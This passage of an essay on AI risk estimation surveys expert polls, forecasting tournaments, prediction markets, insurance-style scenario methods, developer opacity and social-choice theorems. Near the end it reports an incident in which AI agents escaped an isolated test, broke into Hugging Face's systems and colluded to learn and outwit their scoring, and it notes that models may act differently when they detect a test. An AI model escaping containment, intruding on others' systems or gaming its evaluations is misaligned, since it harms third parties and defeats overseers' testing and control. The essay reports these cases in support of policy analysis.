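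*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates from 241 models made by 33 developers. Their agreement with the median human estimate adds little evidence, because the models learned from text in which people discuss such estimates.

### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion,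 and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high, and we cannot tell by how much from the replies alone. The complaint about built-in assumptions applies less to the headline figure, because people answering the general question did not have to assume that such machines will exist. Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is more serious, because anyone using the figures in a cost-benefit analysis would be treating what may have been a few seconds' thought as a measurement. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, made the related complaint that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

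Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to run the survey, but a weaker one for putting the result into a formula.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) examines researchers' concerns without using probabilities. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey that asked, among other questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand, giving each up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common worry (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Existential risk was named in 3% of answers and the alignment or control of AI in 4%, so at most about 7% named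 either.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But the UCL results do not contradict those of AI Impacts. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The two surveys also rank the dangers similarly. In AI Impacts' latest round, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% who were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. A planner needs a probability, and no one can derive one from the UCL question, which measured what researchers put first.

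The UCL survey's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses that the team analysed come to 4.3% of the people invited. The survey is therefore at least as open as AI Impacts' survey to the objection that the people who chose to reply were unrepresentative.

Researchers can at least ask experts to compare policies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual, but only five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic safeguards. These estimates are close to the form p(s | a), although the experts had to guess what the safeguards would achieve as well as how large the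 risks were. The study also set a low threshold for catastrophe, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

### Forecasters who keep score

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and measures their accuracy over time, according to a Bloomberg article relayed in Greek by Insider.gr. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%.

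FRI scored the tournament's early predictions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across the four questions about AI's performance on tests, including this one, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

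FRI found that accuracy on the short-term questions was not associated with either high or low estimates of long-term risk, so the experts' record on those questions does not show that they are right about extinction. Fast progress on mathematics problems also shows how soon powerful AI might arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The record is better evidence about how much time institutions have. If even the experts expected slower progress than occurred, a government that planned around their dates would have started late.

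FRI's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly asks a large group of experts the same kinds of questions. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, and that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Some LEAP questions have no clear fact to check, such as whether AI progress by 2030 has been "rapid", so FRI asks panelists to predict what share of the panel will later choose that description. FRI first published one result as if it were a 23% probability of rapid progress, then reworded it after a blogger objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The result meant that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% would choose it, the average would be the same, but the probability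 they assigned to a majority choosing "rapid" would be zero. It would therefore be a mistake to use 23% as the probability of rapid progress in a cost-benefit analysis.

### What a price can reveal

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to forecast carefully. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on a new law passing sells for 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% will sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the two sides balance, so people read 30 cents as a probability of about 30%.

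Prediction markets work best for events in the near future. If bonds yield 5% a year and the market pays no interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only about 61 cents today. A contract on an event with an even chance of happening would trade at about 31 cents, so anyone who read the price as a probability would underestimate that chance.

Contracts on human extinction don't work, because a buyer either loses her stake or dies before she can collect. She should pay nothing for the contract even if she thinks extinction is 90% likely, so the price will be close to zero whatever traders believe.

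Alternatively, the pessimist can be paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But this bet is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone with no fear of AI might accept because he needed the money. The terms are therefore weak evidence of either man's probability. Forecasters can also ask about disasters that some people would survive, so that a bet could still be settled. In the spring of 2026, FRI asked its panels about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

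Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed using markets to choose policies. In his system, which he calls futarchy, voters choose a measure of success, such as national welfare, and traders bet on which policy would achieve it. Some bets count only if the government adopts the policy, and others only if it does not. Traders get their money back on the bets that don't count. If the prices imply that welfare would be higher with the policy than without it, the government adopts the policy.

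A cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate for each option, and such a pair of prices can supply misleading ones when the people who choose the policy know something the traders do not. Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk of disaster whether a new system is dangerous or fairly safe. Suppose also that officials have seen some secret test results, so they are more likely to pause if the system is dangerous.

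| | System is dangerous | System is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of disaster without a pause | 40% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster with a pause | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that officials pause | 80% | 10% |

If a pause happens, the system is probably dangerous, and the risk of disaster is about 18%. If no pause happens, the system is probably safe, and the risk is about 9%. Traders who estimated these risks correctly would set prices at which a pause appears to double the risk, although it halves it. The prices would correctly show how often disasters accompany pauses, but the planner wants to know how a pause would change the risk.

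If officials published their test results before trading began, the distortion would disappear. Another remedy is to make the decision by lottery occasionally and honour only the bets placed on those occasions, since a random choice doesn't reflect secret information. That might suit a city choosing bus routes, but few people would accept a lottery on whether to pause a dangerous technology, and there may be only one such decision to make. Under Hanson's full proposal, market prices would determine the decision, so it would no longer be made by an official with secret information. But an employee of an AI company who had seen the results could still move the prices by trading, and a decision to pause would then again be a sign of danger to everyone else.

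### Insuring against imagined disasters

Markets and surveys also tend to describe events in a few words, such as "extinction" or "a terrorist attack". *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI poses a more basic difficulty than missing probabilities, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong and people tend to assume that the worst past event is the worst possible. The paper proposes writing detailed stories of possible catastrophes and having insurance underwriters, who price risks, estimate the odds and the damage.

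The American government already does something like this for terrorism. In a 2024 request for data, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, set off at a named street corner in Atlanta in a light wind from the southwest. No such attack has happened, but insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover downwind.

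Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for AI in which an agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government office, first writes a story of this kind. It then passes the story to a community of underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real incidents and update their estimates. The agency combines the results into a new estimate for that category of risk, publishes it with the story, and then writes another story.

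The arithmetic behind this comes from insurance. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random, and the total loss up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss is the average number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. If a certain kind of attack happens once in 50 years on average and costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion a year, although the actual loss in most years is zero. Carpenter and colleagues then add a steady trend and everyday fluctuations, and the catastrophes appear as sudden drops.

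An analyst who relied only on past events would enter zero for every catastrophe that has not yet happened. A story of how one could happen lets the analyst replace that zero with an estimate. Stories can also lower an estimate. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The plot requires an AI system that complies, access to a laboratory, successful manufacture and an attack that nobody notices, and underwriters can ask how likely each step is. Some stories also include an action that would have prevented the disaster, which helps a planner estimate what that safeguard might be worth.

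Carpenter and colleagues conclude from an analysis of their model that the storytellers and the underwriters should work independently. There is also a good psychological reason to separate them. Every added detail makes a story less probable, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Underwriters may be less prone to this error when they have years of claims to learn from, but they have no such claims for AI catastrophes.

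The risk at a single street corner in Atlanta is also a tiny part of the total risk of terrorism, so someone has to extrapolate from a few scenarios to all the similar events that nobody wrote about. Extinction would dominate the total expected loss. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so even a one-in-10,000 chance each year would add $8 trillion to the expected annual loss. Underwriters have no experience that would help them tell a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance. The method seems better suited to large but limited disasters, such as an attack on a power grid.

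### What developers know and outsiders do not

A few companies hold much of the evidence that forecasters and underwriters need. AI Impacts probably surveys too few researchers from frontier developers, because it draws its sample from conferences and journals where these companies now publish less. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. The surveys therefore mostly collect the opinions of people who see the most capable systems only after release, if at all.

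Developers know how a model behaved during training, what their own tests found and how employees already use systems that the public has not seen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. These areas included where companies get their data, how they keep their models safe and secure, how they test them before release and what happens afterwards.

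Drug companies also test their own products, but the FDA can demand individual patients' records and inspect trial sites. It can also rely on standard terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make side effects countable, which took medicine over a century to develop, according to Carpenter and colleagues. AI companies may not agree on what counts as a model deceiving its users, whereas hospitals will usually agree on what liver damage is.

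The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, calls the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes time to gather. If governments act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent the harm.

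Part of this dilemma is unavoidable, because nobody can yet observe how a future system will behave. But some of the missing evidence already exists in company files, and a government could obtain it without waiting for science to advance. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, legally protecting outside researchers who test models, and creating a system for reporting harmful incidents. These measures would ease the dilemma, and they could be adopted before anyone decides how dangerous AI is.

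Outside evaluators already test some models before release. In the United States, developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies examine frontier models first, according to TVW, though the government has not published the framework for these tests. An evaluator with ordinary access can type in requests and study the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need to be able to inspect a model's internal workings, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and read documents about how the developer built it.

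A clean test result lowers the estimated risk more when the test is more likely to detect the danger. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If their test would detect this ability half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.3%. With a test that would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. Evaluators who can retrain a model and look inside it have a better chance of finding what it can do. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may also behave differently during tests, in which case even a long series of clean results proves little.

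Some evidence never reaches evaluators. A developer can use a model internally for months before offering it to them, and can choose which of its own test results to publish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a redacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Redaction can be justified, since a full account of a weakness might help attackers, but readers cannot judge whether the missing passages would change the estimate.

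The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face shows how much outside investigators can learn when they have closer access. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know about the break-in while it was happening, Insider.gr notes, so for a time OpenAI held evidence that nobody had read. OpenAI later invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. No survey or market could have supplied those details, but the investigators got access only after the attack and only because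 OpenAI invited them.

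## Adding up gains and losses across people who disagree

Even if the AI companies published all their evidence and everyone agreed on what transformative AI would do, society would still have to combine many people's gains and losses into one verdict. Sensible rules for combining them can lead to opposite verdicts, even in a simple case.

### Three rules and one example

If a change would give 60 people $10,000 each and cost another 40 people $20,000 each, it would win a majority vote by 60 to 40. A vote shows which side a person is on but not how much that person has at stake.

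In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that does count how much each person gains or loses. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they actually pay. In the example, the winners gain $600,000 in total and the losers lose $800,000, so the change fails by $200,000. Anyone who adds up dollars across people in a cost-benefit analysis is applying this test.

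The words "whether or not they do" are the controversial part. If each loser lost only $12,000, the losses would total $480,000 and the change would pass. Each winner could pay $8,000 into a fund that fully compensated the losers and still be $2,000 better off. Nobody would be worse off if the winners actually paid, but the change would pass even if they kept the money and left 40 people $12,000 poorer each.

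Quadratic voting also takes account of stakes, but no official has to estimate them. People buy votes, and *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. If each winner in the original example buys one vote and each loser buys two, the change fails by 80 votes to 60.

The losers buy twice as many votes because they have twice as much at stake. Suppose a voter has *u* dollars at stake and thinks that each extra vote has a probability *p* of changing the result. Each vote is then worth *pu* to her. The more votes she has, the more the next one costs, at a rate of 2*v*. She stops buying when the two are equal:

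2v = pu, and so v = pu/2

If *p* is 1 in 5,000, a vote is worth $2 to a winner, who buys one, and $4 to a loser, who buys two. As long as everyone agrees on *p*, each side's total votes are proportional to the total amount it has at stake, so the side with more at stake wins.

*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl 2018) proves that no other kind of price reliably has this effect. If *v* votes cost *v*³, people's votes would rise only with the square root of their stakes. The 40 losers would have about 57 votes for every 60 on the other side, so the harmful change would pass. A price that rises more slowly than the square gives large stakes too much weight. If *v* votes cost *v*^1.5 and each loser lost $13,000, the change would bring a net gain of $80,000 but lose by 68 to 60. As the price approaches a flat rate per vote, whoever cares most decides everything, and as it gets steeper, everyone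 buys a single vote, which results in ordinary majority rule.

### Wealth, collusion and a vote on survival

Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed quadratic voting for politics in *Voting Squared* (2015) to keep majorities from overriding a minority with much more at stake. But if people buy votes with real money, a rich person with a mild preference can buy as many votes as a poor person with a desperate one. Suppose a dollar matters three times as much to each of the 60 winners as to each of the 40 losers, because the winners are poorer. The winners now gain 1,800 units of well-being and the losers lose 800, so the change is clearly good by that measure. It still fails under quadratic voting and the Kaldor-Hicks test, because both count dollars, but a simple majority vote would correctly approve it.

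Lalley and Weyl would avoid this by giving everyone an equal stock of "voice credits" to spend over many decisions. People would save credits on matters they cared little about and spend them where they cared most. As Lalley and Weyl acknowledge, this works only if there are many decisions and none matters too much. A voter who thinks that a decision about AI could determine whether her children live has no reason to save credits. If everyone spends all of their 100 credits on it, everyone has ten votes, and quadratic voting becomes majority rule. Lalley and Weyl advise against using it for high-stakes political decisions without more small-scale experiments.

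Collusion is a problem even when everybody is equally rich. If six of the 60 winners agree to act together, each of them counts the gains of all six and buys six votes instead of one. Their 36 votes plus the other winners' 54 make 90, enough to beat the losers' 80. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) estimates that in an electorate the size of California's, three to seven people with extreme stakes might be able to swing a decision by colluding if nobody expected them to.

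He still thinks collusion is unlikely to do serious damage in a large population. Each member of a secret group would be tempted to cheat by buying fewer votes than promised, and other voters would buy more if they suspected collusion. In his Californian example, a group would in some cases need nearly 100 people to withstand its members' temptation to cheat, and a group that large would find it hard to stay hidden. Robin Hanson argues in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that collusion is a worse problem under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting. Hanson's worry seems better founded for a vote on AI, because the employees and investors of a frontier developer already know one another and share a very large stake, so they could act together without forming a conspiracy.

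Voters also might not follow the theory. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) expect social and psychological forces to determine most votes, and think vote totals could differ dramatically from those the theory predicts. Lalley and Weyl reply with laboratory experiments in which people's votes were roughly proportional to their stakes. But experimenters usually tell participants how much each result will pay them, and nobody can tell a voter what transformative AI is worth to her.

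### What Arrow proved

Many people who say that collective choice is impossible are thinking of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, which builds on a much older puzzle about majority voting. Suppose a society can build AI now, pause, or ban it, and three equally large groups rank these options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
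| Optimists | Build | Pause | Ban |
| Worriers | Pause | Ban | Build |
| Hawks | Ban | Build | Pause |

The hawks most want a ban, but they prefer building to a pause because they think a pause would only let a rival country catch up. Two of the three groups prefer building to a pause, two prefer a pause to a ban, and two prefer a ban to building. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option society picks, most people would prefer another.

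In such a case, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the first vote is between building and a pause, building wins and then loses to a ban. If the first vote is between a pause and a ban, the pause wins and then loses to building. If the first vote is between building and a ban, the ban wins and then loses to a pause. Lovely's complaint that AI companies consult people only about how to adjust the technology therefore applies to the order of the questions as well as the list of options.

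Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- There is no person whose preferences always prevail.
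- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule can meet all five conditions. Slightly relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only the ties in society's ranking may be inconsistent, the other conditions leave power with a group whose members each hold a veto, rather like the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

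The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting meets all the conditions. It also assumes that people might hold any ranking of the options. If everyone judged AI policy only by how fast it let the technology advance, the options could be ordered from a ban to a pause to building now. People could disagree about the best speed, but they would all like an option less the further it was from their favourite. Nobody would then rank the two extremes ahead of the middle, as the hawks do. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that in such cases, with an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins.

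Arrow also let people report only rankings, which don't show how much better one option is than another. Suppose voters instead grade each policy as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and society ranks the policies by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all five conditions once they are restated for grades. But people have to mean the same thing by each grade. A researcher who calls a 5% risk of extinction "acceptable" and a parent who calls a 0.1% risk "terrible" may disagree about the policy or only about what the words mean.

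Cost-benefit analysis avoids the theorem in a similar way, by using amounts instead of rankings. Arrow had excluded amounts on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he held that comparing one person's well-being with another's "has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen later proved that measuring each person's well-being on a numerical scale does not escape the impossibility if the scales can't be compared. An analyst who adds up dollars makes the comparison by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. The example with poor winners and rich losers shows that this assumption is disputable, but it is a much smaller obstacle than a proof that no method can work.

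### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A different theorem is more troubling for decisions about AI, because it concerns people who disagree about both what will happen and what they want. Suppose two countries are considering a race to build transformative AI. The winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 20, and if they don't race, both stay at zero. Each country gives itself a 90% chance of winning, so each expects

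0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7

Both therefore prefer to race. But they cannot both be right, since only one can win. If they shared a probability of 50%, each would expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

No other probability that the two countries agreed on would make the race attractive to both, because each needs a better than two-in-three chance of winning to expect a gain. The two countries together lose 10 whichever one wins.

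Economists usually assume that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. This is the Pareto principle, the third condition on Arrow's list. A planner who follows it has to let the two countries race. But a planner who averages their beliefs and adds up their gains and losses would stop them. The planner would approve the race only if they thought one country was more than two-thirds likely to win and also counted that country's gains and losses more than twice as heavily as the other's.

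Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this conflict is general. They considered a group that combines its members' probabilities into one set, combines their values separately, and then chooses the option with the highest expected value. The group must accept any belief that all its members share and never choose an option if they would all prefer another. The only way to guarantee both is to adopt one member's probabilities and ignore everyone else's.

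Philippe Mongin later reached a similar result from the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. If a planner obeys those axioms and always respects unanimous preferences, then, under some technical conditions, the planner has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a stricter version of the Pareto principle, no rule works. The planner could avoid this problem by adding up people's values if they shared the same probabilities, or by averaging their probabilities if they shared the same values, but people who argue about transformative AI share neither.

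Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, attributes the problem to the Pareto principle. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin calls their agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge. Support for light regulation of AI could easily be spurious in the same way, if some people favoured it because they hoped AI would transform society and others because they were sure it would not.

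In the bridge example, Mongin concludes only that the agreement does not settle whether to fund the bridge, so the funder has no reason to refuse either. The case against the race is stronger, because the two countries would lose by racing whatever odds they agreed on. An obituary of Mongin illustrates his idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

The impossibility disappears if unanimity counts only when people agree for the same reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that under a Pareto condition restricted in this way, society can take a weighted average of people's beliefs and a weighted sum of their values. But there is more than one way to average beliefs, and the choice can determine what the group decides. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) finds that if a group must also revise its beliefs in light of new evidence as a rational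 person would, it has to combine probabilities with a geometric average (multiplying them and taking roots) instead of an arithmetic one.

Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 20%. The ordinary average is 10.5%. The geometric average, rescaled so that the chances of extinction and survival add up to 100%, is 4.8%. In the richer of Jones's models, the highest risk worth taking for faster growth alone was 4.9%, so a planner would accept the AI under the geometric average but reject it under the ordinary one. The geometric average also falls to zero if a single expert puts the risk at exactly zero, however worried everyone else is. A planner using it would have to bar such answers or overrule them.

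Even when people agree on a probability, a planner may be wrong to adopt it. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Each assumes the other drew black, so both report that exactly one white ball has probably come up. An observer who understands their reasoning can work out that there were two. In the same way, if a disaster required two rare faults and two companies had each secretly found a different one, both might honestly report that a disaster was unlikely. A planner who averaged their estimates would repeat the mistake, which the companies could correct by publishing what they had found.

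### When the loss is death

The Kaldor-Hicks test assumes that enough money can make up for any loss. This is reasonable for small risks of death. People take dangerous jobs for extra pay, and at $10 million a life, a person would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000. But the payment people require rises faster than the risk. Someone who would accept that offer would not necessarily accept certain death for $10 million, because the money would be of no use to them after they died.

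Jones's formula for the value of a year of life when γ is 2, which is 7 − 1/*c* if people consume *c* times as much as today, shows how quickly compensation becomes impossible. To accept a probability *x* of immediate death, a person would need enough extra consumption in every remaining year to satisfy

(1 − x) · (7 − 1/c) = 6

To compensate for a 1% risk, consumption would have to rise by about 6%. It would have to rise by 46% for a 5% risk and triple for a 10% risk. At a risk of one in seven, or about 14%, no amount of money is enough. Simply multiplying $10 million by the probability would not reveal this limit.

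Analysts normally avoid the problem by evaluating a policy before anyone knows whom it will kill. A new road might kill ten of the million people who use it, but each of them faces only a one-in-100,000 risk, which has a modest price. This works less well for AI, where many researchers put the risk to everyone at 5% or more.

It is also unclear who would compensate whom for the risk of extinction. If AI goes well, the winners can afford to pay but nobody has died, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Any compensation would have to come in advance, before AI had produced the wealth to fund it.

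When money cannot make up for a loss, the alternative is to ask permission first, as a surgeon does. But refusing the risks of transformative AI protects a person only if the refusal stops everyone else from going ahead. If each of the world's 8 billion people had a veto and 99.9% of them agreed to go ahead, the other 8 million would still block the technology permanently.

A universal veto also protects people from the harms of building AI but not from the harms of banning it. Someone with a disease that AI might have cured has not consented to a ban either. Defenders of the veto can answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them, and the law generally treats it that way. But they would have to argue for that moral position, and a planner who only adds up years of life leaves it out.

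In ordinary politics, people consent to a procedure rather than to each result. They pay taxes they voted against because they had a vote and will have another, and some of them could move abroad. Nobody can move away from a risk of extinction, and there may be no later vote to correct a mistake. Consent to a procedure would therefore have to meet a higher standard. People would need honest information about the risks and a real option to refuse, those outside the countries that build AI would need a say, and someone would have to represent children. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population is one version of this standard, but it faces Mongin's problem. People who voted yes because they believed AI would change little would not have consented to the upheaval that other yes voters hoped for.

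### Whose losses count

All these rules also depend on who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can build a powerful AI now or in ten years, when it will be safer. Building it now would be worth an extra $80,000 to each of the country's 300 million citizens and $10,000 to each of 8 billion foreigners, but it would add half a percentage point to the risk that everyone dies. At $10 million a life, that extra risk costs each person $50,000. Building now would therefore leave each citizen $30,000 better off and each foreigner $40,000 worse off, so it is the better choice if only citizens count, but not if foreigners count too.

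| Who counts | Value of a foreigner's or future person's life | Net benefit of building now |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Not counted | +$9 trillion |
| Citizens and foreigners | $10 million | −$311 trillion |
| Citizens and foreigners | $1 million | +$49 trillion |
| Citizens, foreigners and 20 billion future people | $1 million | −$51 trillion |

If only citizens count, the country should go ahead, because each citizen gains $30,000 on balance. Official analyses often have roughly this national scope. If foreigners count equally, the project does far more harm than good, because the extra risk costs each person $50,000 and each foreigner receives only $10,000 in benefits.

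The verdict changes back if the analyst values foreigners' lives at $1 million. That figure can follow from the usual method, not only from prejudice. The value of a statistical life depends on what people give up for safety, and poor people give up less because they have less. Applied consistently, the method implies that endangering poor people costs less than endangering rich people. One remedy is to use the same figure for everyone, as American agencies do for rich and poor citizens. Another is to give more weight to each dollar that goes to a poor person, which would increase the value of both foreigners' safety and their $10,000 gain.

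The last row adds 20 billion future people, about as many as will be born in the next 150 years at today's rate. Extinction would deprive them of their lives, but nearly all of them would have the technology even if the present generation waited ten years, so they gain almost nothing from building it now. If they count, even at a tenth of the usual value, the case for building now fails.

Whether future people should count is a philosophical question that no aggregation rule can settle. Someone who is never born does not exist to be harmed, and Bostrom's main calculation leaves such people out. Those who want to include them reply that most of us would think it wrong to bury waste that was certain to poison people in 200 years, although none of those people exist yet. This reply only partly succeeds, because the people the waste poisons will exist, whereas extinction would prevent future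 people from existing.

Some utilitarians also give standing to AI systems that might have experiences. They argue that if such systems replaced humanity and lived good lives, the future would still have value, although every human alive at the time would have died. That would shrink the losses in the last row, perhaps to nothing. The argument depends on AI systems being conscious, which nobody knows how to test.

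### The reply from ordinary politics

Governments build roads, set taxes and vaccinate children without having solved any of these problems. Arrow's theorem applies to town council elections as much as to AI, and voters in those elections also differ in their beliefs and values. A new motorway will kill people who never agreed to it. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* quotes Arrow as saying of ranked voting systems, "All I proved is that all can work badly at times."

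Some scholars think the theorem's reputation is a mistake. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition that excludes third options unfortunate, and argues that economists did not need to see the theorem as a disturbing paradox. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, defends comparing how much different people gain or lose from the result of a vote. Parents, judges and emergency doctors make rough comparisons of this kind every day. If those comparisons are even roughly right, a public body can make them too.

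This reply shows that the theorems don't rule out a collective decision about AI, but it gives weaker support to the idea that such a decision would be as acceptable as one about a road. People put up with the Kaldor-Hicks test partly because governments make thousands of decisions. A family that loses from a new motorway may gain from the next hospital, so most people can expect to come out ahead over a lifetime even if nobody compensates them. Governments can also repeal a bad law after seeing its effects. Both defences apply to AI if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society will face many separate decisions over decades. If it faces only a few irreversible ones, people who lose from an early decision may never gain from a later one.

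## What developers gain and risk, and how they could be charged for the harm

Without a collective decision, the choice about transformative AI falls to frontier developers, who have a financial reason to weigh only the gains and losses that reach their owners. An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how far their answer can be from society's. Suppose a company gains $0.5 trillion if its AI succeeds and loses $1 trillion, which is everything it is worth, if the AI causes a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is *x*, the company expects to profit as long as

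(1 − x) · 0.5 > x · 1, and so x < 1/3

The company's country would gain $5 trillion from success, because customers benefit too, but the catastrophe would kill all 330 million people who live there. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $3,300 trillion. The country should go ahead only if

(1 − x) · 5 > x · 3,300, and so x < 0.15%

The company would therefore accept a risk about 220 times as high as the country should.

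A company becomes too cautious when it ignores other people's gains and too bold when it ignores their losses. This company receives a tenth of the gains, so the two errors would cancel out if it also bore a tenth of the losses, but it bears only one part in 3,300.

The company's executives and staff would die in the catastrophe too, which gives them a personal reason for care, but they also have unusually large gains in prospect. The average citizen in the example gains about $15,000 from success, and a 0.15% risk of death costs her the same amount. By the same arithmetic, an employee whose shares would rise by $10 million breaks even at a risk of 50%. (Rich people pay more for safety, so his real limit would be lower.)

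Smaller harms also do not appear in a company's accounts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is AI-generated intimate images made without consent, where the people depicted suffer the psychological and social harm.

### Adopting a technology that may prove dangerous

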